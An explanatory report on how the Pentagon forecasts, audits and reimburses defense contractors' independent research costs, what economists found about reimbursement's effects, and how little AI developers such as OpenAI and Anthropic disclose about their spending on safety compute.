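According to GAO, these specialists check that each project fits the FAR's definition of IR&D and judge whether the forecast costs are reasonable. They may interview project leaders. If a company has many projects, the specialists can review a sample, which typically covers most of the money.

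During the year, the contractor bills its cost-type contracts at provisional rates. DCMA's cost monitors compare actual spending with the forecast, and the contracting officer may adjust the rates if the gap is large.

Take an invented division with an allocation base of $1 billion, half of it in cost-type Pentagon contracts. It forecasts $44 million of research. DCMA's engineers point out that nobody has hired the staff for a $4 million project, so the two sides agree on $40 million. The division actually spends $38 million. Auditors later question $3 million of that, and the contracting officer disallows $1 million:

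| Stage | Research pool | Rate | Charged to cost-type contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's forecast | $44 million | 4.4% | $22 million |
| The agreed forecast, also used for billing | $40 million | 4.0% | $20 million |
| The company's claim for the year | $38 million | 3.8% | $19 million |
| After the contracting officer's decision | $37 million | 3.7% | $18.5 million |

The company has to return $1.5 million. Of that, $1 million is the difference between the forecast and its actual spending. The audit saved the Pentagon the other $500,000 on these contracts, a sixth of what the auditors questioned. Any fixed prices the company negotiated using the 4 percent rate don't change unless a separate audit finds that it withheld accurate cost data during the negotiation.

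### Which claims get an audit

After the year ends, the company files an incurred cost submission, a certified claim for its actual costs. The claim covers contracts whose final price depends on cost, so ordinary fixed-price contracts never go through this audit. DCAA has 60 days to decide whether the submission is adequate, and returns it if not. It must finish any audit within a year of receiving an adequate submission.

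Congress set these deadlines because the agency had fallen far behind. At the end of fiscal 2011 it had a backlog of more than 20,000 incurred cost audits, and some submissions dated from 1996. It had largely cleared the backlog by the end of fiscal 2018. Officials credit this mostly to a sampling method that reduced the number of audits, according to GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025).

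Auditors rate the risk of each submission by its size, the company's record in earlier audits, known weaknesses in its accounting systems, and any specific concern a contracting officer or the audit team has raised. They audit every high-risk submission above $1 billion each year. Until January 2020 that threshold was $250 million. Low-risk submissions below about $100 million have a 0.5 to 10 percent chance of an audit in any year, which works out to between one audit about every two hundred years and one about every ten.

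If the auditors don't select a low-risk submission for audit, they send the contracting officer a memo that says so. The memo can set the final rates, which lets the officer close the contracts without a negotiation.

An audit of the submission may still involve little testing of the research. The auditors first decide which kinds of cost to examine, based on the size of each and how much it has changed since the previous year. An agency official told GAO that IR&D might get more attention if it made up a large percentage of G&A costs and had risen substantially. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it's better at catching sudden changes than long-standing problems. A company that wrongly booked $5 million of contract work as research every year would look consistent from one year to the next.

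### What the auditors look for

When auditors do test IR&D, they start by checking that the company listed the project in the Pentagon's database, kept the entry up to date, and marked it complete when the work ended. The dollar amounts in the database are too unreliable to help with the rest of the audit.

The auditors then check whether the work fits the definition of IR&D, whether the cost is allowable, and whether the company allocated it correctly.

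To test whether work meets the definition of independent research, auditors look at how the company separates research from contract work and whether it follows that practice. Suppose an engineer's timesheets show 30 hours a week on an antenna research project all year, but in March the company signed a contract to deliver a radar with that antenna. The hours after March may belong to the contract. The auditor would have to compare the timesheets with the project description and the contract's statement of work, and might need an engineer's help to understand those two documents.

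Auditors need the timesheets, but alone they are weak evidence of what work was done. They record which project the engineer charged and whether a supervisor approved the charge. They could look the same if the engineer spent the time on something else, or if the company gave a contract task a research project's number.

The legal dispute over the definition also affects this test. The audit steps GAO described in 2020 still followed the broad reading, ten years after *ATK Thiokol*.

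To decide whether a cost is allowable, auditors check that it is reasonable and that the company hasn't carried it over from an earlier year. If the company did the research jointly with a government laboratory, it must leave out the government's part of the work, according to the agency's guidance chapter *Independent Research & Development and Bid & Proposal Costs*. Auditors used to check each project's potential interest to the Pentagon, but the chief executive's determination has replaced that check.

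Allocation is the most mechanical question. The auditor needs the project ledgers, the total cost pool, the allocation base and the company's written accounting practices. With these, the auditor can check whether the company used the right base and kept G&A out of the project costs, as CAS 420 requires. If the company and the government agreed on a special allocation for one contract, the auditor checks that the company followed it.

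A project can pass all of these tests without being worthwhile, provided the company lists it, records its hours accurately and puts the cost in the right pool. It can also fail because the company forgot to update its database entry, even if the research is excellent. DCMA's engineers come closest to examining the research itself, but they do so to advise on costs. An audit of this kind could confirm that an AI developer spent $10 million on a project it had classified as safety research, without showing that the project made any system safer.

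### From a finding to a decision

Auditors list the costs they object to in a draft finding and show it to the contractor, which can accept all or part of it or reject it. The contractor can also supply more evidence. The final report includes the contractor's response and the auditors' reply.

The contracting officer then decides, and can hear from the contractor again before or during the negotiation. DCMA officials told GAO that extra documents often resolve the problems reviewers raise. This means some questioned costs were proper all along but poorly documented. It may also mean that a persistent contractor can persuade the officer to drop a valid finding, and the two cases can't be separated in the totals.

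If the company still objects to the contracting officer's final decision, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. Few disputes are likely to be worth the trouble. ATK Thiokol's dispute over $3.13 million lasted from 1999 to 2010.

Even without a lawsuit, the process can take most of a decade. For a fiscal year that ends in December 2026, the claim is due by June 30, 2027. If the submitted claim is adequate, the auditors have until mid-2028 to finish their audit. DCMA officials told GAO that they must negotiate final rates within seven years of the submission, possibly as late as 2034. By then, the engineers who worked on a project may have left the company, so the auditors and the contracting officer depend heavily on records made during the work.

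### The published result for research

GAO published one set of results specific to IR&D, drawn from DCMA's analysis of 32 sets of forecast rates that officials finalized between October 2014 and February 2020 for business segments of nine contractors. Some sets were agreements with the contractor, and others were recommended by the contracting officer without an agreement. Reviewers questioned about $630 million of $14.4 billion in projected research costs, all of it in 10 of the 32 sets. The Pentagon ultimately removed $202 million, or 1.4 percent of what the contractors had proposed.

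The $202 million is about a third of the amount questioned. It is probably more than the Pentagon saved, because commercial customers and other agencies also share the costs in a research pool. If Pentagon contracts made up 60 percent of the allocation base, removing $202 million would lower the costs allocated to them by about $121 million.

These were also forecasts, which reviewers can cut because a project isn't IR&D or because the company has overestimated its spending. GAO doesn't break down the $202 million by reason, so the figure doesn't measure how often contractors misclassify contract work as research. The analysis also leaves out costs that auditors questioned after companies had spent the money, and any violations of the Cost Accounting Standards. Those later audits would be better evidence of whether contractors report their research spending honestly.

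The figure of 1.4 percent could be so low for at least three reasons. Contractors may mostly follow the rules, which is easier when the rules are generous. DCAA's guidance acknowledged that projects were less likely to fail the "potential interest" test, which was still in force then, because it was so broad. Contractors may also leave out doubtful projects because they expect someone to check. Or the reviewers may miss a good deal. GAO reports that the Pentagon doesn't comprehensively audit all IR&D projects and costs.

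Suppose 3.5 percent of the proposed costs were improper, reviewers looked at projects that made up 80 percent of the money, and they found and removed half of what was wrong there:

$$0.035 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.014$$

The result is 1.4 percent. Reviewers would get the same figure if only 1.4 percent of costs were improper and they caught every dollar. To tell whether they missed any improper costs, the Pentagon would need to audit a random sample of research projects very thoroughly and publish what it found. DCAA already samples low-risk submissions, so it could probably do something similar for research without much difficulty.

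### What the audit system costs and recovers

The other published figures cover all kinds of contract costs, of which research is a small part. They give an idea of how much effort it takes to make contractors' books checkable, but they don't show how accurate the research figures are.

Many of DCAA's auditors work at contractors' sites. In fiscal 2024, the agency had four directorates of roughly 300 employees each for the largest companies. One covered Boeing, for example, and another Lockheed Martin and BAE. A separate unit of about 475 people handled classified work, so auditors can examine the cost of classified research even though the project database leaves it out.

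DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis* gives newer figures for the agency's size and output, and Reynolds summarizes the agency's latest annual report to Congress:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,956 employees | 3,778 authorized positions |
| Funding | $709.3 million | $707.9 million |
| Contract costs examined | $599.8 billion | $788.4 billion |
| Audit reports | 2,465 | 2,480 |
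| Net savings | $5.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Share of questioned incurred costs that officials upheld | 31.4% | 42.6% |
| Savings per dollar spent on incurred cost audits | $3.50 | $1.80 |
| Costs that contractors withdrew from their claims | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |

The agency counted $255.7 billion in incurred costs as examined in fiscal 2024, but about $62.6 billion of that was in submissions it handled with a memo instead of an audit report. It issued 530 reports and 3,058 memos on incurred costs that year. The reports covered about three-quarters of the money because the agency used them mainly for large or risky submissions.

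The auditors took exception to $760 million of the $255.7 billion, or about 0.3 percent. Officials settled $3.04 billion of earlier exceptions during the year and upheld $955 million, which is the 31.4 percent in the table. This share is only coincidentally close to the one-third of questioned research costs that the Pentagon removed from forecasts, since it covers every kind of cost after companies have spent the money, while the forecasts cover only planned research.

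In fiscal 2025, contracting officers upheld a larger share of the costs that auditors questioned, but the savings per dollar fell by about half. Auditors had therefore probably questioned a smaller amount. A high share upheld doesn't necessarily mean better auditing, since auditors could raise it by questioning only the most obvious errors.

The agency presents the $4.2 billion that contractors withdrew from 1,229 submissions in fiscal 2024 as evidence that audits deter improper claims. The total includes costs that companies left out because they expected an audit and costs that they deleted after an auditor questioned them. *Why DCAA’s FY 2025 Report to Congress matters to federal contractors*, a note from the accounting firm CohnReznick, describes the following year's $3.8 billion as costs that companies removed before audits began. That description is only partly right if the agency defined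 the figure as it had the year before.

Nobody knows how much of this money contractors would have claimed without audits. A careful company would leave out its lobbying bills anyway, because the rules plainly don't allow them. But if audits deterred even a quarter of the $4.2 billion, they prevented about as much improper billing as contracting officers disallowed that year, so deterrence could easily be the larger benefit of the system.

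The agency's overall return was about $7.20 per dollar in fiscal 2024. But $1.7 billion of the savings was an estimate of the gains from correcting contractors' accounting systems and practices. Without that estimate, the return would be about $4.80. The agency also doesn't track what incurred cost audits cost contractors, who must find records and answer auditors' questions. Contractors can normally include this administrative work in their indirect costs, so the Pentagon probably pays part of that cost too.

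DCAA has been trying to do the same work with fewer people. It had 4,148 auditors in fiscal 2018 and 3,504 in fiscal 2023, and lost more staff in 2025 through the government's deferred resignation program. It cut the number of steps in its incurred cost audits by 25 percent in fiscal 2024. In October 2025 it began replacing its regional and company directorates with three new ones, for air, land and sea. The agency says that it has saved time without making its audits less effective, but its figures for savings and reports can't really test this, because a missed overcharge wouldn't appear in either.

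### Private accountants

Since 2019, the Pentagon has also hired private accounting firms to do some incurred cost audits, because Congress required it in the law that set the one-year limit. The firms must be independent of the contractors they audit, protect the contractors' confidential data, and follow the government's auditing standards. From fiscal 2020 through 2023 they completed 485 of the 2,408 incurred cost audits, about 20 percent.

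A private audit cost an average of about $45,000, compared with $385,000 for one by the agency's own staff. Private audits recovered about 35 cents for each dollar they cost, compared with $2.38 for the agency's. GAO warns against comparing the two because the private firms were deliberately given simpler, less risky work. The agency's costs also include screening all the submissions and handling those it doesn't audit.

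The quality of the private audits is harder to judge than their price. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (2025) reviewed 16 of them and found that 11 violated auditing standards. In eight, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their conclusions.

In one of these audits, the firm approved $92 million of direct labor costs as reasonable after checking that supervisors had signed the timesheets. A signature is some evidence that the employees worked those hours, but it doesn't show that the company paid them a reasonable amount. The auditors could have compared the pay with salary surveys. In another audit, the firm accepted $1.4 million of equipment rentals based on invoices and accounting entries, which didn't show that the equipment was needed for the two contracts charged for it.

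A third firm tested 59 transactions, a number it chose because it expected to find no errors. There is a good statistical reason for such a number. If 5 percent of all transactions were wrong, the chance that 59 random ones would all be right is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

A sample with no errors would therefore let the auditor say, with about 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 5 percent of transactions were wrong. But the firm found three errors in its sample of 59, which at the same level of confidence only rules out an error rate above roughly 13 percent. The firm's own method then called for a larger sample, but the firm didn't take one.

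These examples involve ordinary contract costs, but most of a research project's cost is also people's time, equipment and computing. Auditors who accept a signed timesheet as proof that pay is reasonable could make the same mistake with an IR&D project.

The Inspector General estimated that the firms may have failed to question up to $940 million in unallowable costs. That figure is the total of all the accounts for which there was too little evidence, so most or even all of the money may have been allowable.

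DCAA disagreed with all the recommendations. It said the DoD Inspector General had looked at only 4.3 percent of the audits by private firms and hadn't shown a systemic problem. It conceded that some documentation could have been better, but thought the evidence was sufficient. The Inspector General replied that the 16 audits it reviewed covered 35 percent of the costs that private firms had examined, and included at least one audit by each of the nine firms.

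The Inspector General had focused on audits in which auditors examined a lot of money and questioned little of it, so the 69 percent rate of flaws in its sample may not hold for all the private audits. But the problems it found were basic, and the sample's size doesn't explain why approved timesheets counted as enough evidence.

The agency's own checks had missed these problems. Its representatives reviewed each private audit with a checklist, but they recorded no violations of the auditing standards on the checklists for the 16 audits. One official said the contract didn't give the representatives the authority to check for such violations, but the Inspector General disagreed.

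GAO looked at 57 private audits, six of which were also in the Inspector General's sample, and found that all had scored at least 96 percent on the agency's checklist. The checklist had at least 91 items, including checks of arithmetic, grammar and whether the report contained the expected parts. GAO didn't itself assess the quality of the audits. An audit could evidently get a nearly perfect score without enough evidence for its conclusions.

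GAO recommended that the agency assess its future use of private firms and tell Congress its plans. The agency sent its assessment in March 2026, reaffirmed the program and promised to review it every year. GAO then closed the recommendation. The Pentagon would rely much more on outside accountants under its September 2026 memo, but audits of financial statements don't usually test whether a research cost belongs to a particular government contract.

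## Whether reimbursement changes how much and what kind of research firms do

A company that gets part of its research costs back from the Pentagon may do more research, choose different research, or move costs it would have had anyway into the research account. Any of these could raise its reported IR&D spending, so nobody can tell from the total alone which one happened. Economists studied the problem in the late 1980s, when negotiated ceilings still limited what contractors could recover.

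### What an extra dollar of research earns back

A company's incentive depends on the *marginal subsidy*, the part of each additional research dollar that the Pentagon repays. Today's rules set no negotiated ceiling, so the immediate subsidy is roughly the share of the company's allocation base that consists of cost-type Pentagon contracts. Under the old rules, a company that had reached its ceiling seemed to recover nothing on further spending. For example, a company with a $40 million ceiling and 60 percent of its business from the Pentagon could recover $24 million whether it spent $40 million or $50 million.

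Most large contractors in the mid-1980s spent more than their reimbursement ceilings, which suggests that reimbursement gave them no reason to do more research. Lichtenberg (1988), in *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment*, argued that this was true only in the short run, because negotiators based each new ceiling partly on the company's past spending.

He tested this with audit agency data on about 275 contractors for 1985 and 1986. If a contractor spent 1 percent more on research, its next ceiling was about 0.2 percent higher. Each ceiling also built on the previous one, so the effect grew to 0.75 percent in the long run. The Pentagon accounted for 69.5 percent of these contractors' sales, and their ceilings came to 70.7 percent of their research spending. The long-run marginal subsidy was therefore

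$$0.695 \times 0.75 \times 0.707 \approx 0.37$$

or 37 cents on the dollar, not far below the average subsidy of 43 cents. By comparison, the federal tax credit for research introduced in 1981 was worth only 7 or 8 cents on the dollar in practice.

But the 37 cents arrived slowly. Lichtenberg's estimates imply that a dollar spent once brought back about 10 cents the next year, 7 cents the year after, and less each year after that. A company that discounts future money at 10 percent a year would value all these returns at about 27 cents.

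Lichtenberg measured the size of the incentive but didn't estimate how much additional research it produced. That estimate would have required knowing how strongly companies respond when research gets cheaper.

### Whether companies do more research

Alexander, Hill and Bodilly (1989), in *The Defense Department's Support of Industry's Independent Research and Development (IR&D)*, tried to estimate how firms' research responds to reimbursement. They worked at RAND, a research organization, and a House committee had requested the evaluation. They studied 12 contractors in detail, interviewed more than 50 current and former officials, and analyzed records from about 100 companies for 1969 to 1985.

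Research managers said that the Pentagon's support helped them win money inside their own companies. Finance officers, who competed with them for that money, agreed. Their agreement is some evidence that the support had this effect, although everyone at a contractor had a reason to defend the payments.

A company that spends more on research can negotiate more support, and more support may lead it to spend more, which made the two effects harder to separate. Alexander and colleagues therefore estimated both at once, counting research and bid and proposal costs together. They found that a company that permanently raised its spending by a dollar could negotiate another 30 to 40 cents of support. An extra dollar of support was associated with about 60 cents of additional spending in the first year and about $2 over five years, of which about $1 would be the company's own money.

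To separate cause from effect, Alexander and colleagues based the $2 estimate on the assumption that a company's defense sales affect how much support it gets but don't directly affect how much research it does. They acknowledged that one could easily argue otherwise. A company that wins more Pentagon business has good reasons to do more research even without reimbursement. When the researchers let defense sales affect research directly, the estimated response fell by about 30 percent, which would reduce the $2 to roughly $1.40. They treated this lower figure as a floor because calculating it required them to misdescribe how the Pentagon set its share.

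Another RAND economist was more skeptical. Camm (1989), in *How DoD Policy Affects Private Expenditure on Independent Research and Development*, compared these two studies with an unpublished paper by John Brock of the Air Force Academy. Brock had assumed that companies couldn't influence their ceilings at all. Camm recalculated some of the results to make them more comparable, leaving out bids and proposals:

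| Study | Years of data | Repaid from an extra dollar of research | Research that goes with an extra dollar of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brock | 1963–1981 | 50 to 80 cents, for companies below their ceilings | 43 to 71 cents in the first year |
| Lichtenberg | 1985–1986 | 10 cents in the first year, 37 cents in the long run | Not estimated |
| Alexander and colleagues | 1969–1985 | 10 cents in the first year, 23 cents in the long run | 70 cents in the first year, $2.20 in the long run |

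The first-year figures in the last column look similar, but Brock's applies only to companies below their ceilings. Companies above their ceilings could gain only through higher ceilings in later years. Camm calculated that if the Pentagon made ceilings slightly more responsive to spending, it would pay $246 million more toward research that companies were already doing and get about $11 million of new research in the first year. That is 5 cents of new research for each extra dollar of support, far too little to explain the 70 cents.

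Camm suggested several explanations, including that the payments might strengthen research managers in arguments over the company budget, as the interviews implied, and that the statistics might partly reflect a spurious correlation. He concluded that the studies didn't let policymakers predict how a change in the rules would affect research spending. That seems right. Reimbursement probably increases research because it makes research cheaper, but the estimate of $2 for every dollar is much too fragile to rely on.

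Apart from reimbursement, contractors also have a motive to fund research to show that they can perform government contracts. *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts* argues that the government encourages companies to pay for defense research themselves so that it can see which are best able to build major weapons. Lichtenberg had found that private research spending rose by 9.3 cents for each additional dollar of sales to the government, compared with 1.7 cents for other sales. He thought the subsidy partly explained the difference, but a company hoping to win a fighter contract would spend heavily on research even without it.

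Contractors' research spending depends on how the Pentagon pays as well as how much. Alexander and colleagues expected a fixed payment, one that didn't change with a company's research spending, to produce only about 7 cents of additional research per dollar, since contractors would treat it like any other revenue. They therefore opposed proposals to replace reimbursement with a higher profit rate. They also wanted companies to bear some of the cost, because some that sold only to the Pentagon were recovering everything they spent on research and had less reason to manage it carefully.

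More recent studies mostly examine direct government spending on research. Three economists estimated that each dollar the government spends on defense research leads to about 52 cents of additional private research, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2021). This makes it more plausible that public and private research can grow together, but the economists didn't test the effect of reimbursing companies for projects they choose themselves.

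The end of the ceilings in the 1990s would have made a better test of reimbursement's effect, because it sharply raised the immediate incentive for companies that had been spending above their ceilings and hardly changed it for those below. If reimbursement matters as much as the RAND evaluation found, research should have grown faster in the first group. The studies from the 1980s were done before the ceilings ended, so they could not test this.

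### Whether the additional spending is new research

Companies can also increase their reported IR&D spending by relabeling other costs, for example by moving research from a commercial division to a defense division, where the Pentagon will pay for part of it. If companies were doing this on a large scale, their other research should shrink as their IR&D grew. Alexander and colleagues found that it instead rose by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of IR&D.

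This is decent evidence against large transfers between divisions, but the increase is also a little suspicious, because reimbursement for defense research gives a company no obvious reason to spend more on research it can't charge to the Pentagon. A fast-growing company would probably increase both kinds of research, so growth may also explain some of the apparent effect of reimbursement.

The comparison can't distinguish new research from contract costs that a company books as research, which is what the government accused Newport News of doing with its tankers. If a company moves $10 million of design work from a contract into IR&D, its IR&D rises by $10 million, its Pentagon support goes up, and its other research doesn't change. The data would look the same if the company had done $10 million of new research. Some of the estimated response to reimbursement could therefore be relabeled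 contract work, and the studies don't show how much.

The rules of the 1980s also let contractors shift recoveries between research and bid-and-proposal work, and Alexander and colleagues thought much of the work in the two accounts was practically the same. Their main estimates combine the accounts, so shifting costs between them couldn't inflate the result, but some of the additional "research" may have been preparing bids for new contracts.

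The same problem would arise if AI developers benefited from reporting more safety spending. The reported total might rise because they were doing more safety work or because they were counting more of their existing work as safety.

### What kind of research companies choose

On the RAND estimates, reimbursement mainly increases development. For an average company, an extra $1 million of Pentagon support went with these additional years of staff time:

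| Type of work | Additional staff years |
|---|---|
| Development | 27 |
| Applied research | 8 |
| Studies of possible systems | 3 |
| Basic research | 0.6 |

Development makes up about 70 percent of the increase and basic research less than 2 percent. Alexander and colleagues attributed this to the kinds of projects companies have waiting. Reimbursement makes some slightly unprofitable projects worthwhile, and companies have many such projects in development but few in basic research.

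Contractors can still try new ideas in development work. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney used IR&D to develop turbine blades grown as single crystals while the Pentagon's own research contracts funded work on composite materials. The single-crystal blades proved better and went into the most advanced jet engines. This example illustrates why the Pentagon might want companies to choose their own projects, but one famous success is weak evidence about the other 10,000 or so projects that contractors had under way each year.

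Company managers also told RAND that reimbursement let them take on riskier and more varied work. Alexander and colleagues found this plausible but didn't have the data to test it. They did find that additional IR&D added less to later profits than other company research did. One would expect this if reimbursement led companies to fund risky projects they otherwise wouldn't, but also if it led them to fund mediocre ones. They couldn't judge the military value of the additional work from the records.

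In 2020, GAO tried to classify a random sample of projects completed between 2014 and 2018. Two reviewers assessed each project's entry in the Pentagon's database and agreed on a category. They called a project "incremental" if it was a lower-risk effort meant to go quickly into a near-term product, and "disruptive" if it had a higher risk of failure but might lead to a breakthrough in the long term. They classified 67 percent as incremental and 14 percent as disruptive, and couldn't classify the other 19 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the disruptive share of all projects completed in those years was probably between 11 and 17 percent.

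GAO compared this with the innovative commercial companies interviewed for its 2017 report, which generally put about 80 percent of their research money into incremental work and 20 percent into disruptive work. Defense contractors appear more cautious, but the difference may only reflect the projects that reviewers did not categorize. If those projects split in the same proportions as the rest, the contractors' figures become 83 percent incremental and 17 percent disruptive. If they were all disruptive, the disruptive share would be 33 percent. Reviewers may have had particular trouble recognizing the most novel work because contractors leave classified and sensitive details out of the database.

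The comparison also mixes two measures, since GAO counted projects while the commercial companies described how they divided their budgets. A contractor with eight small incremental projects and two large disruptive ones would split 80 to 20 by number but could spend most of its money on the disruptive work.

GAO found that 38 percent of the 2,242 independent research projects contractors completed in fiscal 2018 matched one of ten Pentagon modernization priorities, such as hypersonics, cyber and quantum science. Defense One's *Pentagon, Defense Contractors Are Out Of Step On Tech Innovation, GAO Finds* misreported this as only 40 percent of contractors' independent research dollars. GAO's own concluding chapter also described the share of projects as a share of spending.

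The 38 percent isn't a good measure of how companies responded to those priorities either. The Pentagon drew the priorities from a strategy it issued in January 2018, when many of the projects that finished that year must already have been under way. The list also left out things the Pentagon wanted to buy. One contractor cited the Army's plans for long-range missiles and new combat vehicles, where companies had to do research to compete for the contracts. Contractors said they had to meet such existing needs to stay profitable, while many of the ten priorities would take years to mature. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that the list wasn't meant to restrict what companies worked on.

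Contractors may favor safe projects because of reimbursement, because the Pentagon is their main customer, or because most companies favor safe projects. GAO's figures can't separate these causes, since the agency didn't examine similar companies that received no reimbursement.

### Research, dividends and buybacks

Contractors' payments to shareholders have made their research budgets a political issue. Critics argue that more of the money contractors spend on dividends and on buying back their own shares should go into research and factories.

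In April 2023 the Pentagon published its first comprehensive review of contract financing in more than 35 years. Three universities and a federally funded research center did the main analyses, according to the Department of Defense. The study found that the defense industry as a whole was financially healthy and had become healthier over time, partly because of how the Pentagon finances contracts, HSToday reported.

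The study found that contractors' profit margins and cash generation improved between 2000–2009 and 2010–2019, but the share of their spending that went to IR&D and capital investment fell. Dividends and buybacks rose by 73 percent, a figure that Army Technology attributes to Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. By contrast, according to POGO, a watchdog group, trade associations described the industry's health as "fair to poor" or failing, and one said that profits were mostly too low to pay for the investment the Pentagon wanted.

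The share can fall even when companies do more research. Suppose a contractor has $10 billion to spend and puts $4 billion into research. If it later has $15 billion and puts $5 billion into research, the share falls from 40 to 33 percent although research spending has grown by a quarter. The Pentagon's payments for IR&D were rising late in the period.

The study's figures suggest that reimbursement isn't enough to keep research growing as fast as the rest of a company's spending. They don't test the effect of reimbursement, because the Pentagon reimbursed research in both decades. The Pentagon proposed 16 actions based on the study, according to a 2024 GAO report.

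President Trump took up the complaint in an executive order on January 7, 2026. The order targets contractors that, according to the White House, put buybacks and dividends ahead of investment in production. Breaking Defense (2026) published figures from the consulting firm McAleese and Associates that seemed to support him. They showed that seven of the largest contractors had generated $21.2 billion in free cash flow and returned 98 percent of it to investors.

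Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid for capital improvements and for research, which companies normally treat as an expense of the year. The 2 percent these companies kept was therefore not their whole budget for research and factories. A contractor could double its research budget and still return 98 percent of what remained. The 98 percent figure does show that these companies kept very little cash for additional investment.

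After the order, executives from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, L3Harris and General Dynamics said they expected to keep paying dividends. They also promised that their companies would spend more of their own money on production capacity and new capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Primes ‘Committed to the Dividend’ but Pledge More Production*. If some of that money goes into IR&D, the Pentagon will reimburse part of it through the companies' cost-type contracts.

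## What AI developers disclose about safety spending, and why defense cost rules rarely reach them

Nobody outside the leading AI developers can say how much they spend on making their systems safe. Unlike defense contractors, which have to record their research by project and show auditors the records, AI developers can choose which figures to publish and how to define them, and can stop publishing at any time. Most published figures are shares of *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and serve customers.

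### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more. A promise of 20 percent of all OpenAI's compute would have been far larger.

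The schedule was unclear too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said the company never explained how to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its total supply then tripled annually. That is roughly how fast its spending on compute has grown, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The possible readings then diverge quickly:

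| Year | Total compute | 20% of the total | 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5% of the 2023 amount, every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Second | 300 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Third | 900 | 180 | 20 | 5 |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 540 | 20 | 5 |
| All four | 4,000 | 800 | 80 | 20 |

The common misreading is worth 40 times as much as the narrowest reading of the actual words.

About half a dozen people who knew its work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent. It drew its compute from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. A later New Yorker investigation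 put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the shortages began, but Leike's public account supports them. The team fairly clearly got much less compute than it expected. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the team would have received 1 or 2 percent early on if most of the compute was to come in the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so we don't know whether the rest would have come.

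The company did not answer Kahn's questions. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman thanked Leike in a public post and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. When five US senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the whole company, although people close to the company had apparently understood that it was for the team.

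On that company-wide reading, the pledge is probably easy to keep. In the table, 20 percent of the 2023 amount is less than 1 percent of the fourth year's compute, and OpenAI might use that much on testing it would do anyway. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps the pledge, because it hasn't published how much compute it had secured in July 2023 or what safety work counts.

### What developers publish now

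Anthropic has published the most direct figure, estimating that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems carried out used about 12 percent. The two shares may overlap, since an AI agent can work on safety.

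The 6 percent covers one week, which the company chose. It leaves out the salaries of safety researchers, and its denominator leaves out the compute that serves customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan for evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor measures like this one, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. If the plan goes ahead, these evaluators would be the industry's closest equivalent to the government auditors who work at contractors' sites, although they would presumably be checking a category that Anthropic defined itself.

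In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its investors' returns against the responsible development of AI. This duty doesn't commit the company to any amount of safety spending.

The filing also opened the company's accounts. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It is tempting to multiply:

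$$0.06 \times \$8.945 \text{ billion} \approx \$537 \text{ million}$$

At best this is a rough upper limit on six months of spending on safety compute. It assumes that the week in July was typical and that all the compute went to research. If half the compute served customers, the figure falls to about $268 million.

Dollar totals are also a poor guide to a company's priorities when its spending is growing quickly. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A developer whose spending grows that fast could halve safety's share of its compute in a year and still report a large increase in safety spending.

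US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense, but not a separate figure for safety research. A company selling shares may not want to volunteer one, because investors might see safety work as a cost that rivals avoid. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent commentator's close reading of the filing, argues that the document plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. The same company has the opposite incentive with regulators, who would like to hear that it spends generously on safety.

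OpenAI has not listed its shares, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the press. According to the analysis *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These figures don't show what OpenAI used the compute for.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent in the 2023 pledge. It is measured against the work being monitored, so 100 units of training would need 20 more for monitoring, which would be about 17 percent of the total. Monitoring also may not belong in the same category as research on how to align future systems. A developer that counted monitoring as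 safety spending would report a far higher safety share than one that treated it as a normal running cost.

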